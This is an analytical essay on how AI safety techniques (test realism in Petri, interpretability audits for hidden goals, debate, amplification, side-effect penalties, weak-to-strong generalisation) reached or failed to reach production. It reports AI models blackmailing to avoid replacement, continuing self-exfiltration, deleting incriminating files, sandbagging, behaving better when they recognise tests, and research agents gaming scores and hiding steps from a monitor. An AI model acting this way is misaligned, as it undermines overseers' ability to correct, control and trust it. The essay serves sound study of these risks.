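Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, tried to make the tests harder for models to recognise as tests. Some clues are unavoidable. For example, a test of how a model handles secret information has to give it secret information. Other clues come from careless test design, such as a simulated user who behaves oddly, tools that return inconsistent results, or a temptation so convenient that it looks planted. Anthropic added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and triggers a rewrite of any that seem implausible. The company also revised the written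 scenarios by hand, adding names, places and background so that the auditor had less to invent.

Together, the changes made Claude models mention being tested less often, with a median reduction of 47.3%. At that reduction, a model that had mentioned it in 20% of conversations would do so in about 10.5%. The reduction was 37.2% with the classifier alone and 21.7% with the rewritten situations alone.

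Anthropic could measure only what the models wrote, so it had no firm evidence of how much the changes reduced cases where a model recognised a test without mentioning it. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative in the more realistic tests. When researchers read the conversations, they found that this was probably because the temptations now came later and among more routine material. Some models missed them, so a lower score could mean that the test had become weaker.

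By its third version, Petri had an optional add-on called Dish, which runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software that the model would have in actual use. This removes some differences between test and deployment that a model could notice. But if a model misbehaves only on a rare input that no auditor thinks to write, or that would take an impossible amount of computation to construct, it will pass every audit of this kind, however realistic. Finding such a fault might require evidence from inside the model.

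### Training against the audit

An audit also loses value if developers train models to do well on it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used Petri both as an independent check and as a training target, which makes the difference between the two uses clear.

In the main experiments, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked as researchers, trying to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, in small open models. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and used the scores on several public benchmarks to decide what to try next. When tested afterwards with Petri, the trained models behaved better than the originals in almost every comparison. This is good evidence of a real improvement, because Petri played no part in choosing the methods. By contrast,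 improvements on a single benchmark did not carry over to other tests.

The team then ran 12 agents for a week on each of two larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. This time the agents tried to improve Petri's own scores across all ten failures at once. The scores improved reliably, but they are weaker evidence than the scores in the first experiments. A model could raise them by behaving better, by learning how Petri's simulated conversations differ from real ones, or by learning what kind of text the judge model scores highly. Over-optimising against a reward model causes the same problem, and here the audit served as the reward model.

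A monitor caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and the team excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score through random variation. Others had built training data to imitate the benchmark or hidden a forbidden step from the automated reviewer.

These experiments do not show that Anthropic trains its released models against Petri, but the method is close to usable for that. In a further trial, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The trained model came close to the released model's alignment scores on the ten failures, though Chen and colleagues cautioned that this does not amount to matching the released model's alignment overall.

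According to *Gemini 2.5*, Google runs the tests that inform its release decisions separately from the team that develops the model. Developers hear the general findings but never see the individual prompts, so they cannot train on them. This is harder with Petri, because its built-in situations are public. If a developer has trained on them, somebody else must write new ones before the audit can be an independent check again.

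## Do interpretability and tests for hidden goals now inform release?

Anthropic has used both interpretability and tests for hidden goals to inform releases since 2025. Tests of behaviour have led the company to change a model's training before release. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, has mostly changed how Anthropic understands and describes the results of those tests. These methods do less for the product than most other alignment methods developers have adopted. RLHF made models more useful and AI feedback saved money, but customers can't tell whether a developer has studied a model's internals.

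### Two goals that look the same from outside

The same good behaviour can come from different goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives the example of a system that learns to turn on a lamp by pressing a button. If the button is the only way to turn on the lamp, a system whose goal is light and one whose goal is pressing buttons will act identically throughout training.

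The paper also describes a more worrying possibility, which it calls deceptive alignment. For example, a robot plays five rounds on a small grid. Its developers want it to reach corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. The developers can modify the robot only after each of the first two rounds. If it goes to B in the first round, they change its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both of the first two rounds, they leave it alone, and it can go to B in the other three. A robot that understands this will therefore behave well until training ends.

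To do this, a system must have a goal that extends beyond the current round of training, understand to some degree what training rewards, and expect the threat of modification to end. The paper left open how likely these conditions were, but a system that met them could pass any behavioural test it recognised as a test.

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper, described a possible remedy the same year in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI, wanted developers to examine what a system had learned before deploying it, so that if they found a dangerous goal they could discard the system and try again. His team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher altered an image classifier, perhaps so that it labelled any picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle, and another had to find the change using only interpretability tools. Hubinger cautioned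 that inspection would help as long as the system was not trying to deceive the tools, but deceptive systems are the most dangerous.

### Finding a concept and suppressing it

As a language model reads, each layer of the network represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the list. Researchers can find one by comparing two prompts. In work reported in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, they gave the model two sentences, one introducing a fictional scenario and the other a real one, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first:

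*v* = *h*(fictional) − *h*(real)

To suppress the concept, they subtracted a multiple of *v* from the activations at every position in the text:

*h*′ = *h* − α*v*

Suppose each list had only two numbers, with (3, 1) for the fictional sentence and (1, 1) for the real one. Then *v* is (2, 0). If α is 1, an activation of (2.5, 4) becomes (0.5, 4). The first number falls, while the second, which may carry other information, stays the same. In a real model the lists are much longer and concepts may overlap. α must be large enough to have an effect but not so large that the model writes nonsense.

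A sparse autoencoder finds directions in a model's activations without anyone choosing a concept first. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations using only a few features at a time from a very large set. Researchers work out what a feature means from the passages that activate it and the words it makes the model more likely to write. One feature in Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to false statements and invented terms, and raised the probability of words such as "fake" and "fraud".

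An active feature shows that the model has represented something, but not that its behaviour depends on it. Researchers test for that dependence by suppressing the feature. They also have to suppress random features just as strongly, because any large enough disturbance might change the model's behaviour.

### Searching for a planted goal

Nobody knows for certain what goals a commercial model has, so researchers practise on models with a planted goal. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in March 2025, Samuel Marks and others trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams that did not know the goal then had up to three days to find it.

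The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. The result is good evidence that access matters, but weaker evidence that interpretability does.

Contests like this need skilled people, who cannot repeat a contest once they know the answer. Anthropic's auditing agents can repeat one as often as needed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that one agent uncovered seven of ten behaviours planted in test models. Anthropic had developed that agent for the release assessment of Claude 4.

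### Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

The May 2025 assessment of Claude Opus 4 was Anthropic's first broad examination of a new model for hidden goals, deception and sabotage. The company said the assessment built on the planted-goal research. It relied mainly on interviews with the model, simulations that tempted it to misbehave, and reviews of its training, with only "lightweight interpretability pilots". Anthropic found no sign of a coherent hidden goal.

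Anthropic changed the model in response to some of the behavioural findings. Early versions readily followed instructions to do harm, such as planning terrorist attacks. Anthropic made several rounds of changes, which included restoring a training dataset it had left out by accident, and judged the problem largely solved. It reported other findings but changed the model little or not at all in response. If Opus 4 believed it had already begun copying itself off Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic added training against this very late, so the released model still largely behaved this way, and the company relied on its security to prevent a real escape. In a fictional office where Opus 4 learned that engineers would soon replace it, it often resorted to blackmail, doing so in 84% of attempts even when the replacement shared its values.

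Interpretability had a larger part in the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that autumn. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, no one had examined a frontier model's internals before release until then, which makes this the first documented use of interpretability in production. The model rarely misbehaved when it said it was being tested. The researchers wanted to know whether it also recognised tests without saying so, and behaved better as a result.

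Researchers compared the final model with an early version from its post-training. On tests for misaligned behaviour, features related to fake or fictional content were among those that had grown most. The researchers then suppressed these features and other directions related to testing or fiction while running the model through 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour.

Without suppression, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test more than 80% of the time and never took a misaligned action. Suppressing some directions raised the rate of misaligned actions to between 1% and 5%, with a highest rate of 8–9%, while suppressing others had no such effect. Suppressing ten random features produced no misaligned actions. In one scenario, the model could delete incriminating files before a compliance check. It normally refused, without mentioning a test, but it deleted the files when a direction for testing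 was suppressed.

Suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests raised its rate of misaligned actions to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research, but left it at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Even with this suppression, it did no worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the original 100 scenarios. Recognising tests therefore explains some of the newer model's good behaviour, but probably not all of it.

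Other possible explanations are that a direction for "fictional" might also carry some of the model's tendency to behave ethically, or that suppressing it might have damaged the model's reasoning. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, and suspected that noticing a test simply reminded it of its principles. If so, the tests would still overstate how well the model behaves in ordinary use.

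Anthropic released the model and described it as very likely one of the most trustworthy available. Evidence from the model's internals qualified that description and strengthened the case for more realistic tests, but Anthropic did not report changing the release because of it. The company recommended that developers make examining a model's internals a standard part of pre-release testing.

### From system cards to risk reports

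Anthropic has continued the practice. According to a later card, it again suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested, and used interpretability to investigate a few cases in which the model had deceived by omission. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with labels such as "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

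Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic reported that its interpretability analyses indicated the model recognised these actions as transgressive while taking them. This finding is useful because the remedy for a model that misunderstands a rule may not work on one that understands it and breaks it anyway. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported only that misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. It restricted access to Mythos 5 because of the model's hacking ability, not because of these findings.

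Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The company had seen only modest effects on behaviour, and called this a trend to watch closely. Here too, the finding informed how the company described a model it released.

The assessments have a more formal role in Anthropic's risk reports. In February 2026, Anthropic made the alignment assessment one of the numbered claims in its analysis of whether its models might sabotage its work. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, also considered how the company had monitored training and how well the model could keep secrets. In August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The rating combines many kinds of evidence, so the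 change does not show how much interpretability contributed.

Anthropic uses these assessments to argue that its models are safe, so it matters whether they would catch a dangerous one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's release audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations with each model, and Bowman, who has a similar role in real audits, reviewed the results.

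Bowman classified all five correctly within the two hours allowed, and wrote that he "would try hard to block broad deployment" of the saboteurs. The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements of intent, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of conversations. Bowman found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

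This shows that the audit could affect a release if a model misbehaved openly. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide from auditors, and the evidence came from what the models wrote and did. The test therefore provides little evidence about the kind of deceptive system that motivated inspection in 2019.

OpenAI and Google also look for hidden goals. For example, Apollo Research checked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking for deliberate underperformance, but this check did not determine the model's safeguards. Google studied whether models take shortcuts without mentioning them. These tests examine behaviour and written reasoning, not the models' internals, so the evidence that interpretability has entered release practice comes from Anthropic.

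### Finding nothing

The main objection to these tools is that they are incomplete. An autoencoder captures only part of what a network computes, and a dangerous goal might involve features that nobody has labelled or thought to check. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that grew during Sonnet 4.5's training, but acknowledged that its experiments were "far from airtight".

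Experiments with planted behaviours support the objection. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58% without looking inside the model. It used another model to write many varied fragments of text for the tested model to continue.

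Internal tools helped with the easiest group of models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the strongest training against confession, the tools made the investigator slightly worse. One tool, which pushed models towards honesty, often made them admit to faults they did not have. Some failures occurred because the investigator had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

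Britain's AISI ran a harder contest, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities on tests by imitating a weaker model. After 160 hours, a second team had classified only one of the five correctly. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, detected deception that behavioural methods had missed. But odd habits that the first team had given to harmless models, such as overusing double negatives, also set off the probes.

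With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the second team classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every model that was hiding its ability. It also improved some harmless models, so it did not reliably show which models were hiding ability. Developers don't need to know that to measure what a model can do, and Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training before dangerous capability tests.

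Supporters of interpretability can accept that it cannot prove a goal absent and still value it for evidence that behaviour alone cannot provide. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment, for example, showed that a perfect score depended partly on the model recognising the test. Such evidence is better at casting doubt on a reassuring result than at confirming one. If a model misbehaves when a concept is suppressed, the developer learns that the good test result depended on that concept. But if nothing changes, the developer may have suppressed the wrong concept.

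No one yet knows how often auditors would find a goal that arose by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted behaviours may be easier to find than accidental ones, because narrow training changes a small, readable part of the network. But Taylor and colleagues think deliberate training may make a model harder to catch, because the model can hide its ability without reasoning about it in writing.

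## Which proposals of the same kind have not entered production?

Several of the researchers who developed RLHF also proposed debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. Yet in October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was no documented case of a leading developer using such protocols in production. Penalties for side effects, assistance games and weak-to-strong generalisation have also stayed mostly in research. Some products contain simplified versions of these ideas, so whether the ideas count as adopted depends on how closely a product must follow the original proposal.

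### Debate

In debate, two models argue before a weaker judge. Early experiments mostly tested this without training the debaters, and the results were mixed. Debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and helped less when everyone had the same information.

The strongest training result comes from Google DeepMind, where Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). The model wrote a solution as the solver, then attacked it as the critic, and a smaller model judged whether the final answer was right. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the effects of training.

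Without the critic, the setup is ordinary AI feedback, and the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary AI feedback and training on correct answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

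Debate worked only after the team limited the critic to 150 words. In earlier runs, the critic swayed the judge by writing at length and won almost every time. When the team weakened the judge, the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

People may be better judges of debates than weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five experiments to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology. In the main debate experiment, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Initial accuracy was low partly because the team had about half the judges start with a false belief about the topic. Hearing a single expert argue for one answer did not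 help. Results for AI judges varied. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. Even after debate, people's accuracy was not far above guessing between two claims, so their judgments would be a noisy training signal.

The theory is also unfinished. Irving and colleagues showed which answers a judge could in principle check through debate, but *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the field should focus on whether training can produce a model that gives those answers. A dishonest debater can also make an argument so complicated that the opponent knows it is wrong but cannot find the faulty step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits a newer set of rules, the prover-estimator protocol, with progress on this problem.

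### Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling

The clearest claim to have used amplification in production comes from Deep Cogito, a small company. *Cogito v1 Preview* (April 2025) announced five models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all trained by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". In this method, a model first spends extra computation on a problem, for example by reasoning at length or sampling several answers. Further training then teaches it to reach the better answer directly, and the cycle repeats. VentureBeat reported that customers could use the models through two companies' APIs.

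Deep Cogito's account of how it trained a released model would count as documented production use if its method were the one proposed in 2018. But in that proposal, a person broke each hard question into parts and combined the answers, so human judgement shaped every round. Deep Cogito describes no such person and presents freedom from the overseer's limits as the method's main advantage. It supports the method with scores on standard benchmarks, which measure ability, not alignment. DeepSeek did something similar when it spent extra computation on its proof verifier and trained the verifier on the results.

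Full recursive reward modelling needs several levels, with the agent trained at each level helping people judge the agent at the next. OpenAI's critics for summaries and code provide only one.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that any of these three methods is ready for the tasks that would need it most, such as deciding whether a new model is safe. Irving, a co-author, helped propose debate. Splitting such a task into parts leaves some that still need expert judgement, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. The results are also hard to combine. Suppose ten studies each have a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous model. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but could be close to one in ten if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption. Bowkis and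 colleagues argue that existing protocols offer no good way to tell these situations apart.

### Penalties for side effects

Attainable utility preservation is meant to keep a cleaning robot from knocking over vases without anyone having to list vases as valuable. The designer chooses some other goals the robot might have had, and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them:

*R*′(*a*) = *R*(*a*) − λ × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(nothing)

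*R* is the ordinary reward, *Q*ᵢ is how well the robot could achieve goal *i* after taking an action, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two other goals, and *Q*ᵢ is 10 for each if the robot does nothing. A shortcut through the vase earns a reward of 5 but lowers one of these values to 4. With λ at 10, the shortcut scores 5 − 10 × 6/20 = 2. A detour that earns 4 and changes neither value scores 4, so the robot takes the detour.

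*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lists the obstacles. Someone has to compute every *Q*, which is feasible in a small simulated world but not for an agent using the internet. There is also no principled way to choose λ, and no guarantee about how often the agent will still do harm. The paper replaces the *Q* values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models, and adjusts λ while the agent works:

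new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

where η is the size of the adjustment and α is the rate of harm the operator will accept. If α is 5% and η is 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a safe one lowers it by 0.005. It therefore takes 19 safe actions to undo the caution that follows one failure. On programming tasks, weaker overseers using this method restrained a stronger agent that was trying to misbehave, and the rate of violations stayed close to the target. But the method has to learn after each action whether it did harm, so it cannot correct for damage that nobody notices. It also works while a model is running and does not change its training.

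Penalties in training can teach an agent to do nothing. *RLVP* (2026) reports that agents trained only on a penalty, with no reward for finishing the task, completed no tasks in any run, because inaction avoids every penalty. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents in tests, not in training.

OpenAI has trained at least one released model to avoid a particular side effect. Its programming models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training the model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarding the model for not undoing them. OpenAI did not connect this to the earlier research. The reward covers one harm that OpenAI had already seen, while the original penalties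 were meant to catch harms that nobody had thought of.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ₕ, *a*ₘ; θ), which depends on the situation *s*, both their actions, and a goal θ that only the person knows. The machine benefits from asking questions and watching what the person does to learn θ. Fooling the person doesn't help it, because its reward depends on the real goal rather than on a rating.

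Researchers long regarded assistance games as too hard to solve beyond toy cases, because the machine has to plan while uncertain about the goal and needs an accurate model of how people behave. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses as goals. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong. The paper's algorithm learned to predict the goal and the person's next actions, then used those predictions to plan. If a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, the assistant removed the others.

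Players rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation. The result shows that assistance games can work on a large problem. It does not show that they beat current practice, because the imitation-trained assistant had few recordings of the expert to learn from and the team did not compare its method with full RLHF.

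Laidlaw and colleagues suggested a version for chatbots in which one language model plays a user with a hidden goal and another judges whether the assistant achieved it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on small models. In a study with 283 people, the trained assistant beat the original 58% of the time when the simulated user had learned from real users' messages, but only 51% of the time, no better than chance, when the simulated user was an ordinary chatbot playing a role. A realistic model of people therefore still seems necessary. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) identified a class of games that can be solved exactly because the person can reveal the goal in a single action, but tested it only on a simple block-building task. None of these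 studies reports use in a commercial product.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

OpenAI researchers proposed weak-to-strong generalisation in 2023 as a way to study how people might supervise models smarter than themselves. A small model labels examples, and a large model trains on those labels, mistakes included. The hope is that the large model already understands the task well enough to learn what the labels were for without copying the errors. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the usual measure of success:

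performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports the best figure and the most discouraging trial. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods for judging chat replies and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents working in parallel then recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. However, the student had only 4 billion parameters, and the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which made the score easier to game. The team also tried one of the agents' ideas, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's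 production training infrastructure, but the gain was half a point, within the noise. The researchers suspect that they elicited the model's own preferences poorly by asking only for a one-letter choice.

In the experiments in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), students improved more when teacher and student were close in size. This is another concern, because people supervising a far more capable system would face a large gap in capability.

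A weaker model can also help by designing the training, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in the experiment with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that this training closed 65% of the gap to a perfect alignment score, compared with 72% for the released model. OpenAI's training of GPT-4.5 on data from smaller models is closer to production use, but OpenAI gave other reasons for it.

### Does a simplified version count?

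Bodkin and colleagues make this claim in one sentence of a review of earlier work, and they did not survey developers' practices. The claim concerns frontier laboratories, so Deep Cogito's models do not contradict it. OpenAI's code reviewer and Constitutional AI are stronger evidence against it, because both use AI to extend supervision and leading companies have used them to shape or check products.

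The code reviewer resembles the opening of a debate, but the writer of the code does not reply, and the two are not in a contest that rewards each for exposing the other's errors. AI feedback is even less like debate, and Kenton and colleagues use it as the baseline whose failures debate is supposed to prevent.

Bodkin and colleagues therefore seem right about the protocols as originally proposed, although some of this research has reached products. A method can reasonably be counted as adopted if the product keeps the part that was meant to make it safe. ChatGPT's training counts as RLHF because people's comparisons still trained the reward model. Deep Cogito's version of amplification does not count because it leaves out the person, and OpenAI's reward for preserving edits does not count as a general penalty on side effects.

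### Why these proposals stayed in research

Of these ideas, only weak-to-strong generalisation is reported to have failed on a developer's production infrastructure, and a single trial of one variant is weak evidence against the whole approach. Debate more likely stayed out of production because it takes more training and developers haven't needed it. Training with debate raised accuracy by only two points and took more steps, partly because the solver got only half of each batch and the team cut the learning rate to a quarter. Where correct answers exist, a developer can get better results by training on them directly.

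The need may grow, though perhaps not in the form debate's inventors expected. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI work could overwhelm human reviewers long before any single piece is too hard for an expert. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Debate would help with that volume only if AI models judged most of the debates, and the results with weaker AI judges are a reason for caution.

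Side-effect penalties and assistance games fit language models poorly in their original form because both require the value of every situation, which nobody can calculate. Recent versions use language models to estimate these values, so this obstacle may not last.

Developers may also have adopted some of these proposals without disclosing it. Google DeepMind tested debate on one of its Gemini models with a proprietary algorithm, and outsiders could not easily tell if the company later used the method in a product. There is no evidence that it has, but developers sometimes use a method before they discuss it publicly, as Anthropic did when it trained Claude on an early version of its new constitution.

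Debate had advocates inside a leading laboratory and a promising small experiment but has not entered production, so those two advantages are not enough. Usefulness to customers helps explain why developers adopted RLHF and code review, but they adopted dangerous capability tests without it. These cases cannot show how often safety proposals succeed, because all of them are well-known ideas. The true rate of adoption is probably lower than they suggest, since proposals that nobody tried to build are harder to find.

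A method's absence from production is also weak evidence that it is a bad idea. Companies mostly learn whether a method improves their current models, but several of these methods are meant for supervising work that people cannot check. Debate could be worth using for that work even if it is a poor way to train a model on mathematics. The critic's bluffing is better evidence against debate, because a judge who could not check the work would have even more trouble noticing an invented quotation or a false objection.

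## How long were the lags, and what set them?

For the seven methods, the time from proposal to first documented production use ranges from about three months to about nine years. These figures depend heavily on the starting date chosen, and several methods have more than one defensible starting date. The long waits most likely occurred because language models were not yet good enough for the methods to work. Cost and usefulness to customers are more closely related to how quickly a method then spread to other developers, although even that relationship is loose.

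In the table, a bare year means that the lag could be wrong by several months, and the dates for routine use are judgements.

| Method | Proposal | First experiment | First documented production use | Routine use | Lag from proposal to production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | 2015, Christiano's posts | June 2017, Christiano and colleagues | January 2022, OpenAI on InstructGPT | 2023 | About 7 years |
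| AI-written critiques | 2018, Irving and colleagues | 2022, Saunders and colleagues | October 2025, Trębacz and colleagues, for code review | 2026, for code review | About 7 years |
| AI feedback | December 2022, Bai and colleagues | The same paper | March 2023, OpenAI on GPT-4 | Late 2023 | 3 months |
| Rewards for reasoning steps | April 2022, Ought | 2022, Uesato and colleagues | 2025, DeepSeek, for a proof-writing model | Not reached | About 3 years |
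| Dangerous capability tests | 2014, Bostrom | 2022–23, ARC | March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 system card | 2024 | About 9 years |
| Red teaming by language models | February 2022, Perez and colleagues | The same paper | November 2024 at the latest, OpenAI | 2025 | At most 2 years 9 months |
| Audits for hidden goals | 2019, Hubinger | March 2025, Marks and others | May 2025, Anthropic on Claude Opus 4 | Uncertain | About 6 years |

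Two rows are especially doubtful. Olah's team was already practising audits on image classifiers in 2019, so March 2025 is only the date of the first published contest on a language model. DeepSeek's verifier judges finished proofs rather than scoring a model's reasoning line by line. If that case does not count, step rewards have gone more than four and a half years without a documented production use.

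### Where the count begins

Human comparisons took four years and seven months to reach production, measured from the June 2017 paper to OpenAI's announcement on 27 January 2022. Measured from Christiano's 2015 posts, they took about seven years. If only the full method counts, the first clear evidence of production use is the model that Scale AI described in late 2022, which makes the lag almost five and a half years from the paper and between seven and eight from the posts.

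AI feedback has the shortest lag, possibly under three weeks. Bai and colleagues published the method on 15 December 2022, and Anthropic dates its first use on Claude to 2023. Claude's launch doesn't establish the exact lag. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) announced the wider release on 14 March, after a few months of private testing with companies such as Notion and Quora, but did not mention Constitutional AI.

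A lag this short partly reflects when companies choose to publish. Company researchers can work on a method for months before they describe it, and their colleagues can start using it before the paper appears. Leike and colleagues had already proposed the broader idea that AI should help people judge other AI in November 2018, as part of recursive reward modelling. Measured from then, the lag for AI feedback is four years and four months.

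The choice of starting point matters even more for dangerous capability tests. The lag is about nine years if counted from Bostrom's tripwires, but minus two months if counted from the paper by Shevlane and colleagues, because OpenAI reported ARC's tests before that paper came out.

The table also leaves out ideas that have not yet entered production practice. These include debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling, which date from 2018, about eight years ago, and weak-to-strong generalisation, which is about three years old. The median of the seven lags in the table is about six years. Adding the three 2018 proposals raises it to about seven, however long they eventually take, because more than seven years have already passed for each. Critiques for labellers have not entered production practice either, two and a half years after OpenAI announced that it was starting to introduce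 them.

### The seven years before InstructGPT

Only human comparisons have a record detailed enough to divide the wait into stages.

At first, the expense of human feedback was an obstacle, which Christiano described as serious even for experiments. In *Efficient feedback*, an undated essay on Arbital, he imagines a system that answers questions in ordinary language. People could write answers for it to imitate, but training would then give no credit to good answers that differed from theirs. They could instead rate the system's own answers, but those ratings would be of little use for training a different system, and new ones would be needed as the system changed. Christiano suggested training a second model to predict the ratings. Comparisons might work better than scores, because people could become stricter as the answers improved without adjusting the scale. This is close to how OpenAI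 later trained ChatGPT.

The 2017 paper largely removed that objection by showing that people needed to judge less than 1% of an agent's interactions with its environment. The next obstacle was language. OpenAI got good results there only in 2020, after models had improved and much work had gone into labelling. By then the aims were partly commercial. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* gives the short-term goal as finding out whether the technique helped models with "useful tasks". Turning the result into a product took until January 2022.

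Doubts about cost therefore account for roughly two of the seven years, weak language models and inconsistent labelling for about three, and product work for most of the rest.

### Capable models, insiders and commitments

Several of the other methods probably also had to wait for more capable models. Even after CriticGPT, which was built on GPT-4, Trębacz and colleagues had to add reasoning, tool use and wider access to the code "to clear the adoption bar". AI feedback needed judges that could apply a written rule, which OpenAI's smallest grader could not do reliably. Before about 2022 there was little point in testing whether a language model could copy itself to a new server or auditing it for a hidden plan.

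Even experts found it hard to predict when models would be good enough. Christiano expected debate and the splitting of tasks into parts to start working in interesting ways on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He later judged that this estimate was wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

Red teaming by language models and step rewards fit this explanation less well. DeepMind's red-teaming loop worked on an existing model in February 2022, yet the first confirmed production use came more than two years later, though OpenAI may simply not have mentioned earlier use. Step rewards also worked on the models of 2023 but did not clearly become part of general-purpose training. The explanation is also too easy to apply, because anyone can say of a method that arrives late that the models weren't ready.

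Employing a method's inventors clearly helped developers adopt human comparisons, critiques and AI feedback, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient. ARC ran the first dangerous capability tests from outside the companies, and OpenAI was the first to confirm using red teaming by language models in production, although the method came from DeepMind. Debate still hasn't reached a product, even though its inventors worked at leading developers.

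Laws and public commitments came too late to explain most of the first uses. OpenAI published the GPT-4 test results six months before Anthropic released the first safety framework, and more than two years before the European Union's testing duties began. Laws and commitments better explain why capability testing continued. Once three companies had tied their safeguards to test results, none of them could stop testing without breaking its own policy or publicly rewriting it.

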